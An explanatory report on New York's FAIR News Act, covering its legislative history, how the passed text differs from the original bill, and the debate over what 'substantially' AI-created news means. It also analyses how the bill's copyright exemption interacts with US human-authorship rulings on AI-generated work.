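# New York's FAIR News Act and the labelling of AI-generated news

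## What is the NY FAIR News Act, and has it become law?

The New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or NY FAIR News Act, is a state bill that would require news organisations to label content substantially created by generative AI. Its sponsors are Senator Patricia Fahy, a Democrat from Albany, and Assemblymember Nily Rozic, a Democrat from New York City who chairs the Assembly's Consumer Affairs and Protection Committee. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in June 2026. It appears not to be law yet. The decision is Governor Kathy Hochul's, and no report of a signature or veto had surfaced by 5 December 2026.

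Generative AI means AI models that produce new text, images, audio or video based on patterns in their training data. Examples include a chatbot that turns a police press release into a news story and a program that makes a realistic picture of a street protest from a typed description.

The bill was much broader when its sponsors announced it in February 2026. It also had rules on human review, confidential sources and newsroom jobs, all of which were removed before it passed. Much of the confusion about the bill comes from mixing up its versions.

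### From filing to passage

Fahy filed the bill in the Senate on 7 July 2025, according to the log of votes and amendments in FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*. Rozic filed the companion bill in the Assembly on 13 August and amended it on 19 December, according to FastDemocracy's Assembly log. Fahy told the Senate that soon after she filed the bill, a website falsely announced that it had already passed. The site named no directors and no source, and she thought the story was AI-generated, John Whittaker of the Post-Journal reported in *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*.

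The Senate bill was almost seven months old when its sponsors launched it publicly on 2 February 2026. Many accounts date the bill from that launch, partly because the title of the sponsors' press release, New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026), presents it as the introduction.

On 6 May the sponsors and several unions held a press conference on the Million Dollar Staircase in the state Capitol. The speakers included the host of Slate's podcast *What Next*, an associate director at CBS News and the union chair at the publisher Ziff Davis. They were still promoting the long version of the bill. The announcement, Writers Guild of America East's *WGAE, SAG-AFTRA, DGA & NewsGuild Rally Albany* (2026), described provisions for human review before publication and safeguards for sources.

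Three weeks later the sponsors cut nearly all of it. The New York State Senate's print of 28 May kept the duty to label and an exemption for copyrightable content, but had no means of enforcement. It also kept a long definition of "automated employment decision-making tool", a term that no remaining clause used, which suggests some haste. The Assembly's print of 29 May added a section on enforcement by the attorney general, and the Senate matched it on 1 June. The same print letter can refer to different versions in the two chambers, which could mislead anyone checking a claim about the bill. The Assembly's 8962-A is the long text from December, while the Senate's 8451-A is the shortened one from May.

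The Senate passed the bill on 4 June by 53 votes to 7. The next day, four days after the wording was finalised, the Assembly took up the Senate's text in place of its own and passed it by 130 to 1. Both Republicans and Democrats co-sponsored the bill and voted for it. George Borrello, a Republican from Sunset Bay, was one of the seven senators who voted against it. He told the chamber that he agreed with the general idea, but he objected to the loose phrase "substantially composed" and to the attorney general's new power, which he feared could lead to politically motivated cases. Fahy answered that help from tools such as spell check would not count.

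### The two versions

The table compares the February version (S.8451/A.8962-A) with the passed version (S.8451-B/A.8962-B). Its entries follow the printed text of the bill as filed, in the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), and the Senate's final print.

| Provision | February version | Passed version |
|---|---|---|
| Label rule: a conspicuous statement that generative AI substantially created the content | Yes | Yes |
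| Copyright exemption: no label on content eligible for copyright registration | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure to news workers of when and how their employer uses generative AI | Yes | No |
| Human review rule: a person with power to approve, deny or modify AI-made content reviews it before publication | Yes | No |
| Notice, consent and a chance to bargain before an employer lets AI train on a worker's output | Yes | No |
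| Protection of existing union contracts and bargaining rights | Yes | No |
| Displacement ban: no loss of jobs, hours, pay or duties through generative AI | Yes | No |
| Source safeguard: employers protect sources and confidential material that AI can access | Yes | No |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | No | Yes |
| Effective on the sixtieth day after becoming law | Yes | Yes |

The legislature did not change the bill's opening findings, which still assert "a strong interest in the preservation of human news work" and an intent to protect journalists, although the bill no longer contains any clause on jobs or working conditions.

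Supporters' descriptions of the bill were also out of date after the amendments. Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026), the coalition's statement on passage, quotes the president of the state's union federation praising the bill for "ensuring oversight". The passed version has no oversight rule. Claims that the bill requires human review describe the February version.

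### Who is for it and who is against it

Unions have backed the bill since its launch. The first endorsers were the New York State AFL-CIO (the state's union federation), the Writers Guild of America East, the Directors Guild of America, the NewsGuild of New York and SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen performers and broadcasters. By May, the Writers Guild of America West, the national NewsGuild-CWA, CWA District 1 and the Freelancers Union had also endorsed it. The bill also had support from unionised staff at ABC News, CBS News, *The New York Times*, *The New Yorker*, *El Diario* and several regional papers.

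Supporters start their case with a gap in state law, which has no provisions on the use of AI in journalism, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026). Many newsrooms have written their own AI policies, but Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, argues in an interview for the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) that publishers can change these at will and that nobody can enforce them. Supporters also say that if the public knows which news a machine wrote, it has better grounds to trust the rest.

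The sponsors also cite a broadcasters' figure that more than 76% of Americans worry about AI "stealing or reproducing" journalism. Labels don't prevent such copying, so the figure is weak support for this bill.

The unions lost most of what they had asked for. In February the Directors Guild praised the bill for requiring consent before AI is trained on news work, but the version that passed does not include that requirement. The unions still supported it, and Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York (2026), called it "an important first step".

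News employers oppose the bill. The state's broadcasters helped form a coalition that they say includes nearly every news entity in New York, and in early June the New York News Publishers Association joined them and other trade groups in a letter urging the Assembly's Speaker, Carl Heastie, to oppose it. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* objects that liability would depend on the tool used to produce a story, not on whether the story is true, and that a local station could be liable for a national or international report it bought, even if it didn't know AI had written it. It also objects that the attorney general could investigate any newsroom to find out whether a story needed a label. Diane Kennedy, president of the publishers' association, makes the same complaint about investigations in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to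 Disclose GenAI Use*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

Two free-speech organisations, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, oppose the bill on First Amendment grounds. The R Street Institute, a think tank, is more concerned about the cost of compliance. Its *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), by Spence Purnell, argues that national outlets can absorb the legal costs, while small local ones would label everything defensively or give up useful transcription and translation tools.

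Yet the broadcasters also expect the Act to have minimal practical effect, because nearly everything they air is eligible for copyright and so exempt. If they are right, few stations would ever have to run a label, and the burden they fear must come from having to show a state investigator that each story is exempt.

### What the governor can do

In New York, a bill that has passed both chambers can wait months before it reaches the governor, who calls bills to her desk in batches. She then has 10 days to sign or veto it, and if she does neither, it becomes law, as Hell Gate's *Hochul's Powerful Pen* explains. The last date for a decision on the FAIR News Act is 31 December 2026.

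Hochul can also negotiate a chapter amendment, a change that lawmakers agree to in exchange for her signature. She signs the bill as it stands, and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year. Hochul routinely makes such deals. She spent the last weeks of 2025 negotiating them while clearing more than 100 bills, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). The label rule could therefore still change after she signs the bill. The act would take effect on the sixtieth day after becoming law, which would be 1 March 2027 if she signed it on 31 December, unless a chapter amendment moved the date.

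Little can be inferred about Governor Hochul's intentions from her six months of silence on the bill. In early October she had yet to act on more than half of the year's bills. King (2026), in *Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills*, attributed this to a cumbersome process and election-year politics, and noted that such a backlog is not uncommon. The latest dated evidence that the FAIR News Act was still pending comes from 4 November, when the New York Public Interest Research Group, a consumer and good-government group, counted 388 undecided bills out of 759 and listed the Act among those she should approve (NYPIRG, *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate*, 2026).

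Since then, the governor has decided one large batch of bills. By 16 November she had called up 61, with decisions due by the day before Thanksgiving (Clark, 2026, *Senate Dems pick new deputy, lift leadership caps*). A week later she had signed 40 and vetoed 21, with chapter amendments to at least five of those she signed (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

Public reporting does not show whether the FAIR News Act was among the 61 bills. It probably wasn't, because the 61 were fewer than one in six of the bills pending on 4 November, and the unions and publishers who had fought over the act for months would have had good reason to announce the result. But the lack of a known announcement is not proof, and a signature or veto in late November remains possible.

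### What Hochul's record suggests

In June, Whittaker thought Hochul would probably sign the bill, and pointed to a law she had approved six months earlier. The synthetic performer law, signed on 11 December 2025, requires advertisers to disclose when a person in an advertisement is AI-generated. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Law to Make Advertisers Disclose AI Actors* (2025), it covers avatars that don't impersonate anyone real, applies to all media including social media, exempts audio advertisements, translations and promotions for creative works, and sets fines of up to $5,000 per instance. It took effect in June 2026, within days of the FAIR News Act's passage. SAG-AFTRA was one of the advertising law's biggest backers, according to Hughes's *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI* (2026), and the union describes the news bill as building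 on that win.

Both measures put a notice about AI in front of the audience, and the same union backed both. But advertising is commercial speech, which American courts protect less than editorial speech. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that treating the two kinds of disclosure alike is misguided. A governor could support AI labels in advertising and still hesitate to require them in news.

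More recently, on 20 November 2026, Hochul vetoed A.3411-A, which would have required the owner, operator or licensee of a generative AI system to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology firms had lobbied against the bill. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quotes her veto message, in which she endorsed "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but called the bill "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all". She wrote that it would have covered artistic and expressive output that nobody takes for fact, and that it might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges".

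That bill had passed almost unanimously, so the lopsided votes for the FAIR News Act don't protect it from a veto. A.3411-A applied to every generative AI system, for any use. The FAIR News Act covers only news media content and exempts anything eligible for copyright registration, so it is less open to the objection that it ignores context. It would also require a plain statement of how a particular item was produced, whereas A.3411-A would have attached a warning about accuracy to everything a system produced. But the FAIR News Act regulates the press, which gives a governor worried about free speech in chatbot notices more reason for concern.

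Hochul could also agree changes with lawmakers and then sign the bill, as she has done with AI legislation before. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that in December 2025, after agreeing a revised text with lawmakers, she signed a law imposing safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, over the technology industry's opposition. For the FAIR News Act, a chapter amendment could define "substantially" or narrow the attorney general's powers. Whittaker's forecast predates the November veto and now looks too confident. A negotiated signature and a veto both seem plausible, while a signature on the text exactly as passed seems somewhat less likely than it did in June.

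## Which news would need a label, and who would enforce the rule?

The passed version would add a new article to New York's General Business Law. Section 1801 defines the terms, section 1802 contains the label rule, and section 1803 lets the attorney general enforce it. The three sections fill about a page, and many disputes over the bill come from words they don't define.

### Who counts as news media

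Under the definition in section 1801, a publication or programme in any medium counts as news media if it carries news, entertainment, sports, or information about traffic or the weather. The examples in the New York State Senate's final print include newspapers, magazines, websites, newsletters, cable television, radio and podcasts. There is no minimum size, so a retired teacher who emails a weekly newsletter about high school football would fall under the same rule as *The New York Times*.

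Read literally, the definition includes sitcoms and game shows, because it covers entertainment programming as well as reports about entertainment. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because the article's title and findings are about news. The definition clearly covers sports and entertainment news, as Fahy confirmed when Borrello asked about both in the Senate debate of 4 June, according to *The Stenographic Record* (2026) of the New York State Senate. He then asked about TikTok and YouTube. She called the bill "quite narrow", but said it would apply wherever generative AI had produced the content, unless the copyright exemption applied. An individual YouTuber who reads out AI-written news could therefore need a label.

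The bill's definition of generative AI is narrower than everyday use of the term. It covers only "self-supervised" models, which learn by predicting missing pieces of raw data, such as the next word in a sentence, without people first marking up the examples. A program that inserts the final score into a prewritten sentence does not meet this definition, so match reports and weather bulletins built from such templates would need no label, even if no human looked at them.

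The rule covers any content "accessible within the state of New York", which includes nearly everything online. The sponsors' statement on passage, published by the Writers Guild of America East, describes a narrower duty on news organisations operating in the state. The text would also cover a London newspaper with no office or staff in New York, because New Yorkers can open its pages. However, the attorney general would have to bring the case in a court with jurisdiction over the publisher, which would rule out action against many foreign sites. The rule may also cover archives, because an AI-written story from 2025 that is still online when the act takes effect would be accessible in New York, and the text has no exception for older material.

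It is also unclear who has to apply the label. The sentence in section 1802 that imposes the duty has "any news media content" as its subject and doesn't mention a publisher, author, station or platform. This hardly matters for a newspaper that writes and publishes its own stories, but it matters a good deal when one company makes a story and another runs it.

### Where the label goes

Pages, images and videos must carry a conspicuous label at the top, and audio must begin with a spoken one. The label must convey that generative AI substantially created the content, but the act does not specify exact wording, type size or time on screen.

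A label can convey that message in six words, "Substantially created by generative artificial intelligence." In earlier comments on AI legislation, the New York State Broadcasters Association asked for short labels on radio because long ones drive away advertising. This label takes a few seconds to read aloud, which largely meets that concern.

The FAIR News Act is unclear about where to put the label when only part of a publication is AI-generated. If a newsletter has nine items by reporters and one by a chatbot, a label at the top of the page would make the whole issue look machine-made. A label above the one item would be more accurate but might not count as the top of the page. If an AI-written segment begins 40 minutes into a podcast, the "onset" of the audio could mean the start of the segment or of the episode. The sensible answer is to label the part that AI made, and a court would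 probably accept that.

### What does "substantially" mean?

The rule applies to content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" through generative AI. The bill doesn't define "substantially". When Borrello asked who would decide what it meant, Fahy said there was plenty of case law on the word and that it was "usually where it's most". The table shows how that reading would apply to seven common uses of AI in newsrooms. Its answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on the text, and they don't account for the copyright exemption.

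| Use of generative AI | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing an interview | Probably not | The speaker composed the words, and the reporter chose which to quote |
| Correcting grammar | No | A person wrote the text, and the AI changed small parts of it |
| Research | No | The AI found material but composed none of the published text |
| Writing a headline | Probably not | The headline is a few words out of hundreds |
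| Translating an article | Unclear | A person supplied the facts and structure, but the AI chose every word that readers see |
| Summarising a document or article | Yes, if published alone | The AI composed the whole item; above a reporter's full story, the answer is unclear |
| Writing a full draft | Yes, unless a person rewrites most of it | The AI composed most of the text |

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who studies the use of AI in hiring, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the word is "very amorphous". She asked whether a newsroom could safely use AI to polish grammar but not to do research, and she doubted that lawmakers knew where the line was. She also thought a regulator probably couldn't work out how much AI was used in each article, podcast or video.

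Schellmann's two examples are among the easier cases. The rule's verbs, such as "composed" and "authored", describe making the content, so they don't cover a story that a reporter writes herself after using a chatbot to find a court filing. Fahy's exclusion of spell check supports this reading. But Schellmann's wider complaint holds for translations, summaries and drafts that a person has partly rewritten, all of which are common in newsrooms.

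Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. An AI-written headline is a tiny share of a news story, and so is an AI-written bullet-point summary of the kind many sites now put above an article. Neither needs a label if the rule applies to the page as a whole, but both do if it applies to the headline and summary separately, because AI composed all of each.

Fahy's answers in the debate don't fully agree with one another either. Minutes after saying that "substantially" usually meant most, she described the target as AI-generated news without "human oversight, human input, human creativity". A story that a chatbot drafts and an editor then checks line by line would need a label under the first test, because AI wrote most of it, but not under the second, because a human oversaw it. The act's text fits the first test better, because it has no exception for stories that a person has reviewed.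 Her appeal to case law doesn't settle what "substantially" means, because in copyright law, which she mentioned in particular, courts can treat the copying of a short but important passage as substantial, even if it is much less than most of the work. A judge could consult her remarks but would not have to follow them.

Hoodline (2026), a local news site, marked an article about this bill "AI Assisted". The article wrongly said that the bill still required human review. A reader can't tell from the mark whether AI wrote the article or tidied it up. If AI wrote most of it, the mark would not satisfy section 1802, which requires a statement that AI *substantially created* the content, but if AI only tidied it up, the site would need no label. Many outlets that already disclose their use of AI would have to make this distinction for the first time.

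### How the attorney general would enforce it

Section 1803 gives enforcement to the attorney general alone. It provides no right to sue for readers, rival publishers or unions.

The attorney general's office would gather evidence, using subpoenas if necessary, and reach its own view of the facts. It would then give the publisher at least five days' notice and apply to a court in a special proceeding, a fast kind of civil case that a judge can often decide on written papers. If the judge found a violation, they could issue an injunction forbidding further violations and could also impose a fine. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove that the missing label had harmed or misled anyone.

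The five days serve as notice of the case, but the text doesn't make them a grace period for fixing the problem. A publisher that added the label on the second day might persuade the judge that an injunction was unnecessary, but it would still have broken the rule and the judge could fine it.

Borrello asked whether the attorney general could go through all the news in the state looking for AI. Fahy said no, "it's only where it would be challenged". The broadcasters maintain that the office could examine every newsroom. Neither description quite matches the bill's text. The attorney general can issue subpoenas only in connection with a proposed court application, so the office has no general power to inspect newsrooms. But section 1803 doesn't require a public complaint before an investigation starts, and the attorney general decides when to propose an application. Fahy was describing how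 she expects the office to behave, and a future attorney general could behave differently.

An investigation could also be intrusive. A finished article rarely shows how much of it a machine wrote, and AI-text detectors give only an estimate. To prove a case, the office would probably want drafts, editing histories and reporters' chatbot prompts. A newsroom would need to have kept these records to defend itself.

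These powers work best against publishers that can be identified and located, which may not be the ones that worry the sponsors most. Fahy told the Senate that the site with the false report about her bill called itself National USA, apparently to resemble *USA Today*. She also cited complaints by Casey Seiler, editor of the Albany *Times Union*, that other outlets use AI to rework his reporters' stories without credit or payment. An anonymous site abroad can ignore a subpoena, so the powers could burden established newsrooms such as the *Times Union* more than the sites that copy them.

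### What would a violation cost?

The penalty is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, the same as in the state's law on AI performers in advertisements. The amounts are fixed, but the court "may" impose them, so it could choose not to.

The text doesn't define what counts as a single offence. Suppose a small website publishes 21 stories without the required label, and the attorney general brings them all to court in one case. If each story is a separate offence, the first costs $1,000 and the other 20 cost $5,000 each, for a total of $101,000. If together they are one offence, the penalty is $1,000.

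Both ways of counting violations are reasonable. Section 1802 applies to "any" news media content, which suggests that each unlabelled item is a separate violation. But a higher fine for a "subsequent" offence makes most sense as a punishment for a publisher that has already been caught and carries on, and courts tend to read unclear penalty clauses narrowly. The attorney general could also try a third count, even harsher than the first, in which a story that ran on a website, in a newsletter and on the radio would be three violations.

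A $101,000 penalty could ruin a local site. But counting all of a site's unlabelled stories as one violation would leave the law with little force against mass producers of AI news. A site that published 1,000 unlabelled stories would owe just under $5 million if each story counted separately, but only $1,000 if they counted as one violation, which it could treat as a running cost. The injunction would then be the main deterrent. The legislature could have avoided the problem by defining what counts as one offence, or by capping the total penalty for small publishers.

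### When the station didn't know

The broadcasters' most concrete objection is about stories that a station buys from someone else. Suppose a news agency in Atlanta has a chatbot write most of a report about a hurricane and sells it to a television station in Buffalo without mentioning the chatbot. Nobody at the station suspects that a chatbot was involved, so the station airs the report without a label.

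Under the passed version, the station appears to have broken the rule. Its programme is news media, it broadcast the report in New York, and AI composed most of the content. Section 1802 doesn't contain "knowingly" or any similar wording. It provides no defence for a publisher that took reasonable care, and no exception for material from an outside supplier. The New York State Senate's copy of the Assembly print has the same wording, so the omission isn't an error in one chamber's version.

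The station could avoid a fine in two ways. The word "may" would let the judge choose not to fine an innocent broadcaster. The station could also rely on the copyright exemption, though it might first need to find out how the agency had made the report. An injunction would be more awkward than a fine, because once a court had ordered the station not to break the rule again, the station could be taken back to court for disobeying the order if it failed to spot another AI-written report.

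The attorney general might prefer to pursue the agency, whose report also reached viewers in New York. The broadcasters have made a similar argument about deceptive AI content, saying that whoever created it should be liable. The version that passed would allow a case against the agency if the courts have jurisdiction, but it wouldn't require the attorney general to pursue the agency first, and the station would still be liable if the office did.

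Strict liability of this kind does give stations a reason to ask how their suppliers produce copy. If ignorance were a complete defence, an outlet could buy cheap AI copy and deliberately avoid asking. Stations would probably seek a new clause in supply contracts requiring agencies to disclose their use of AI. A large broadcasting group could insist on one, but a small station with one source of national news would have less bargaining power, and even a signed promise from the agency would give it no defence under the text. A rule that covered only publishers who knew, or should have known, would keep most of the pressure to ask while sparing those who had asked and received a false answer. The governor and lawmakers could add that standard in a chapter amendment.

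### Small newsrooms and voluntary policies

The R Street Institute warns that small newsrooms would label everything or give up AI because they would be unsure what the rule covers. Purnell says AI tools help these newsrooms cover council meetings and go through public records. He cites a 2023 survey in which about 70% of journalists said their organisations used generative AI for work such as transcribing interviews, drafting headlines and translating.

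Most of those uses are probably safe, however. On Fahy's reading, transcription and headlines need no label, which leaves translation as the doubtful item on Purnell's list. An editor who gave up transcription software because of this bill would be overreacting. A publisher that labelled everything as a precaution would wrongly tell readers that AI had substantially created stories that reporters wrote themselves. Purnell's case is stronger on the consequences of a mistake. The fines are the same for a multinational and a village newsletter, and a subpoena takes up far more of a small staff's time. A small publisher could reasonably avoid AI translation for that reason alone, and readers who rely on news in Spanish or Chinese might then get less of it.

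The New York State Broadcasters Association wrote that the earlier, longer bill would effectively prevent stations from using AI as an innovative tool and so harm local news. That complaint is now much weaker, and the association acknowledges that the final text no longer has the most onerous provisions.

Some people who work in local news don't share the owners' view. Unionised staff at Gannett's regional papers and at *Hudson Valley News* were among those behind the Writers Guild of America East's support memos in May. But those memos backed the February version, which included job protections, and employers would have to pay any fines. The staff's support is therefore weak evidence that a small publisher would find the label rule easy to follow.

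Opponents would rather leave disclosure to newsrooms' own policies. Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and *The Guardian* had published AI guidelines by the summer of 2023, and many others followed. Schleuss objects that publishers can drop such policies at will, and says the act would hold newsrooms to the standards they have set for themselves.

He is right that a voluntary policy is a weak guarantee, particularly when a publisher is short of money and AI copy is cheap. But the passed version would not make those policies binding. It would require only the label, whatever a newsroom's policy said. A newspaper that had promised to have an editor check every AI draft, or never to use AI to write about crime, could abandon that promise without breaking this law.

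Union contracts can bind an employer to such promises. Rottman, who opposes the bill, says contract negotiations have produced the strongest limits on AI in newsrooms over the past two years, and he wants lawmakers to protect that bargaining. But a union contract does nothing for readers of a small non-union paper or a site with no reporters, where the label rule would still apply.

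## What does the copyright exemption leave to be labelled?

The last sentence of section 1802 could exempt most of the content that the label rule seems to cover: "If the content is eligible for copyright registration such disclosure requirement shall not apply." This exemption had been in the bill from the start, though it looks like a concession that publishers won late in the negotiations. Fahy's original text of July 2025, as the New York State Senate printed it, has the same sentence, and so does Rozic's companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in news act* (2025), with one word changed.

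American copyright protects only what human beings create. Because the exemption covers work eligible for copyright, an item needs a label only if AI substantially created it and people contributed too little for copyright. A story that a reporter writes herself doesn't need the exemption, because AI didn't substantially create it. If she creatively reworks a chatbot's draft, the result might still count as substantially AI-made but need no label, because her work has made it eligible for copyright.

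Publishers wouldn't have to register articles to qualify for the exemption. In the Senate debate, Borrello asked whether an article had to be eligible for copyright, have a pending application or carry a notice reserving rights. According to Whittaker, Fahy answered that articles eligible for copyright fall outside the act. Fahy said she was targeting content with no human element or oversight. On that account, the exemption is meant to spare journalism that people make, and it uses copyright law's existing test for human contribution.

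### The human-authorship rule

The leading case on machine-made work is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. Writing for the court, Judge Millett (2025) reasoned that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are people. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can inherit some of the rights.

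The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the justices could still take up human authorship in another case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

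The ruling is narrower than its fame suggests. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court held that he had raised the point too late. Millett also wrote that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI's help. A commentary on a legal publisher's blog, Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, therefore predicts that the human-authorship requirement will have a "thin" practical effect. For New York's label rule, the case settles the question only for news published with no human contribution.

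### Do prompts count?

Most AI-written news starts with a person's instructions, so the next issue is whether writing a prompt makes someone the author of the output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone don't. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the AI system determines how they are expressed.

The Office tested this on Google's Gemini chatbot by asking it for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system filled these in, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. In the Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times doesn't make the user an author, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again, and neither does picking a favourite from the results. The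 Office based this conclusion on the technology generally available in January 2025, and said it might decide differently if users gained enough control over the output.

A court in Colorado may soon test that view. Jason Allen won first place in the state fair's digital art competition in 2022 with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney, entering prompts at least 624 times. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture and Allen sued. He argues that so much prompting easily meets the standard for originality and that AI is a tool like a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The Supreme Court accepted copyright in photographs in 1884. Allen's case was still awaiting a decision in July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described it, and no ruling seems to have followed.

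If Allen won his argument about prompts, a story that a chatbot wrote from elaborate instructions might become eligible for copyright, and the label rule would then cover fewer stories without New York's legislature amending it. A Colorado ruling wouldn't bind New York's courts, but they would have few other decisions to consult.

### What human work is enough?

Allen's Photoshop edits matter more for newsrooms than the argument over his prompts, which has drawn most of the attention to his case. After choosing an image from Midjourney, he used Photoshop to fix cosmetic flaws. The Copyright Office's examiner accepted that he had "added new creative authorship" and offered to consider registration if he limited his claim to his own work, but he declined. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says he could probably have registered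 the picture if he had disclaimed the part Midjourney made.

The Copyright Office requires applicants to exclude AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and the registration then covers what the person contributed. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made using AI. A work can therefore be eligible for registration even if a machine made most of it.

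Copyright covers a person's creative changes to AI output and their creative selection or arrangement of AI-made pieces. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney images, the US Copyright Office protected the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images themselves.

A person's own work can also survive in what the AI produces. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-drawn illustration into an image generator, which turned it into a realistic picture. The Office registered the picture, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it. Feeding in human work isn't always enough, though. The Office refused to register an image that an AI app made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph.

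The word "substantially" leaves it unclear whether AI translations of human-written articles must be labelled, but these decisions suggest that they are probably exempt. A Spanish version of a reporter's English article keeps her structure, her examples and much of her phrasing. The translation would be exempt if a court regarded those as human expression still perceptible in the output. However, the Office has mentioned translation only in passing.

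Copyright requires very little creativity. The Supreme Court has said that "even a slight amount" will do. But hard work without creativity doesn't qualify, and nobody can copyright a fact.

### One story in four versions

Suppose a town board votes to close the public swimming pool. The editor of the local paper gives a chatbot the minutes and asks for a 400-word report.

If the paper publishes the report exactly as generated, the report needs a label, because AI wrote every sentence and the editor supplied only instructions and facts. This is the clearest of the four cases. It would be in doubt only if Allen won his argument about prompts or the Copyright Office changed its position.

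Now suppose the editor lightly corrects the draft by fixing the spelling of the supervisor's name, changing a wrong date and cutting a repeated sentence. A label is probably still due, because these changes make the report more accurate without adding any expression of her own. If she also writes a new opening about the generations of children who learned to swim there, she has added something creative and could probably register a copyright claim limited to those lines. It is unsettled whether that would exempt the other 370 words from the label.

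In the third version, a reporter heavily rewrites the draft. He phones two parents, moves the budget figures to the end and replaces most of the sentences. The report doesn't seem to need a label. Copyright covers his rewriting, and if little of the chatbot's wording is left, AI did not substantially create the report. A dispute could arise if he kept half the draft, but the exemption would probably still protect the paper.

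Creative editing can remove the duty to label, but an editor who checked the draft against the minutes line by line, found no mistakes and changed nothing would still have to label it. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

In the fourth version, the reporter writes the article himself and the editor illustrates it with an AI-generated picture of a drained pool. The article needs no label, but the picture probably does, since nobody drew it and writing a prompt doesn't make the editor its author. This depends on treating the picture separately from the article, and the bill doesn't specify whether it should be.

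### Which "content" has to be eligible?

The exemption applies if "the content" is eligible for copyright, but the bill doesn't define "content". The term could mean the whole page, an article together with its pictures, or each piece of text, image or clip by itself. The table applies these three meanings to the pool story, assuming the story shares a web page with other items.

| Version of the story | Whole page | Article with its pictures | Each text, image or clip |
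|---|---|---|---|
| Published as generated | No label if a person creatively arranged the page | Label | Label |
| Lightly corrected | No label if a person creatively arranged the page | Probably a label | Probably a label |
| Heavily rewritten | No label | No label | No label |
| Human-written, with an AI image | No label | No label | Label on the image only |

Judging copyright eligibility by the whole page would leave the labelling rule with almost no effect. A publisher could have a chatbot write every word of ten stories, then pay someone to order them and group them by theme. The collection would be eligible for copyright, so none of the stories would need a label.

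The wording of section 1802 counts against that result. The New York State Senate's final print lists an image, a graphic and a video alongside a page as things that can carry their own label. That list would be largely pointless if only the page as a whole mattered. Judges also tend to presume that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a statute, as Millett did in Thaler's case. If an AI picture is "content" in the test for whether AI made it, it should also be "content" in the test for whether it is eligible for copyright. The best reading is therefore that each image or clip is assessed separately. An article's text would count as one item, because the list doesn't mention paragraphs.

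This still leaves the pool story with the editor's new opening, in which a person wrote 30 words and a chatbot wrote 370. Under the Copyright Office's practice, the article is eligible for registration, with the chatbot's part disclaimed. Read literally, the exemption would then exempt all 400 words from labelling.

The alternative is that an item is eligible only if it contains nothing to disclaim. That would be closer to what Fahy described, but it would leave the exemption with almost no effect. An applicant has to disclaim text that AI composed, so almost nothing substantially created by AI could qualify. Courts are reluctant to read a clause as having no effect, so they might look for a middle course, such as asking whether the human part is significant to the article as a whole. The bill's text doesn't provide one.

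So the literal reading seems more likely to win, and it makes the exemption very wide. A site could avoid labels by having someone add a couple of original sentences to each chatbot story. Lawmakers could prevent this in a chapter amendment by exempting only the parts of an item that are eligible for copyright, or only items in which a person wrote most of the text.

### Almost no effect, or a puzzle for every editor?

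Opponents of the bill have made conflicting criticisms of the exemption. The New York State Broadcasters Association expects it to cover nearly everything on air, while the R Street Institute's Purnell argues that every newsroom would have to answer an unsettled question of federal copyright law for each article, image and broadcast segment. If the broadcasters are right, the answer would be obvious for most of their output.

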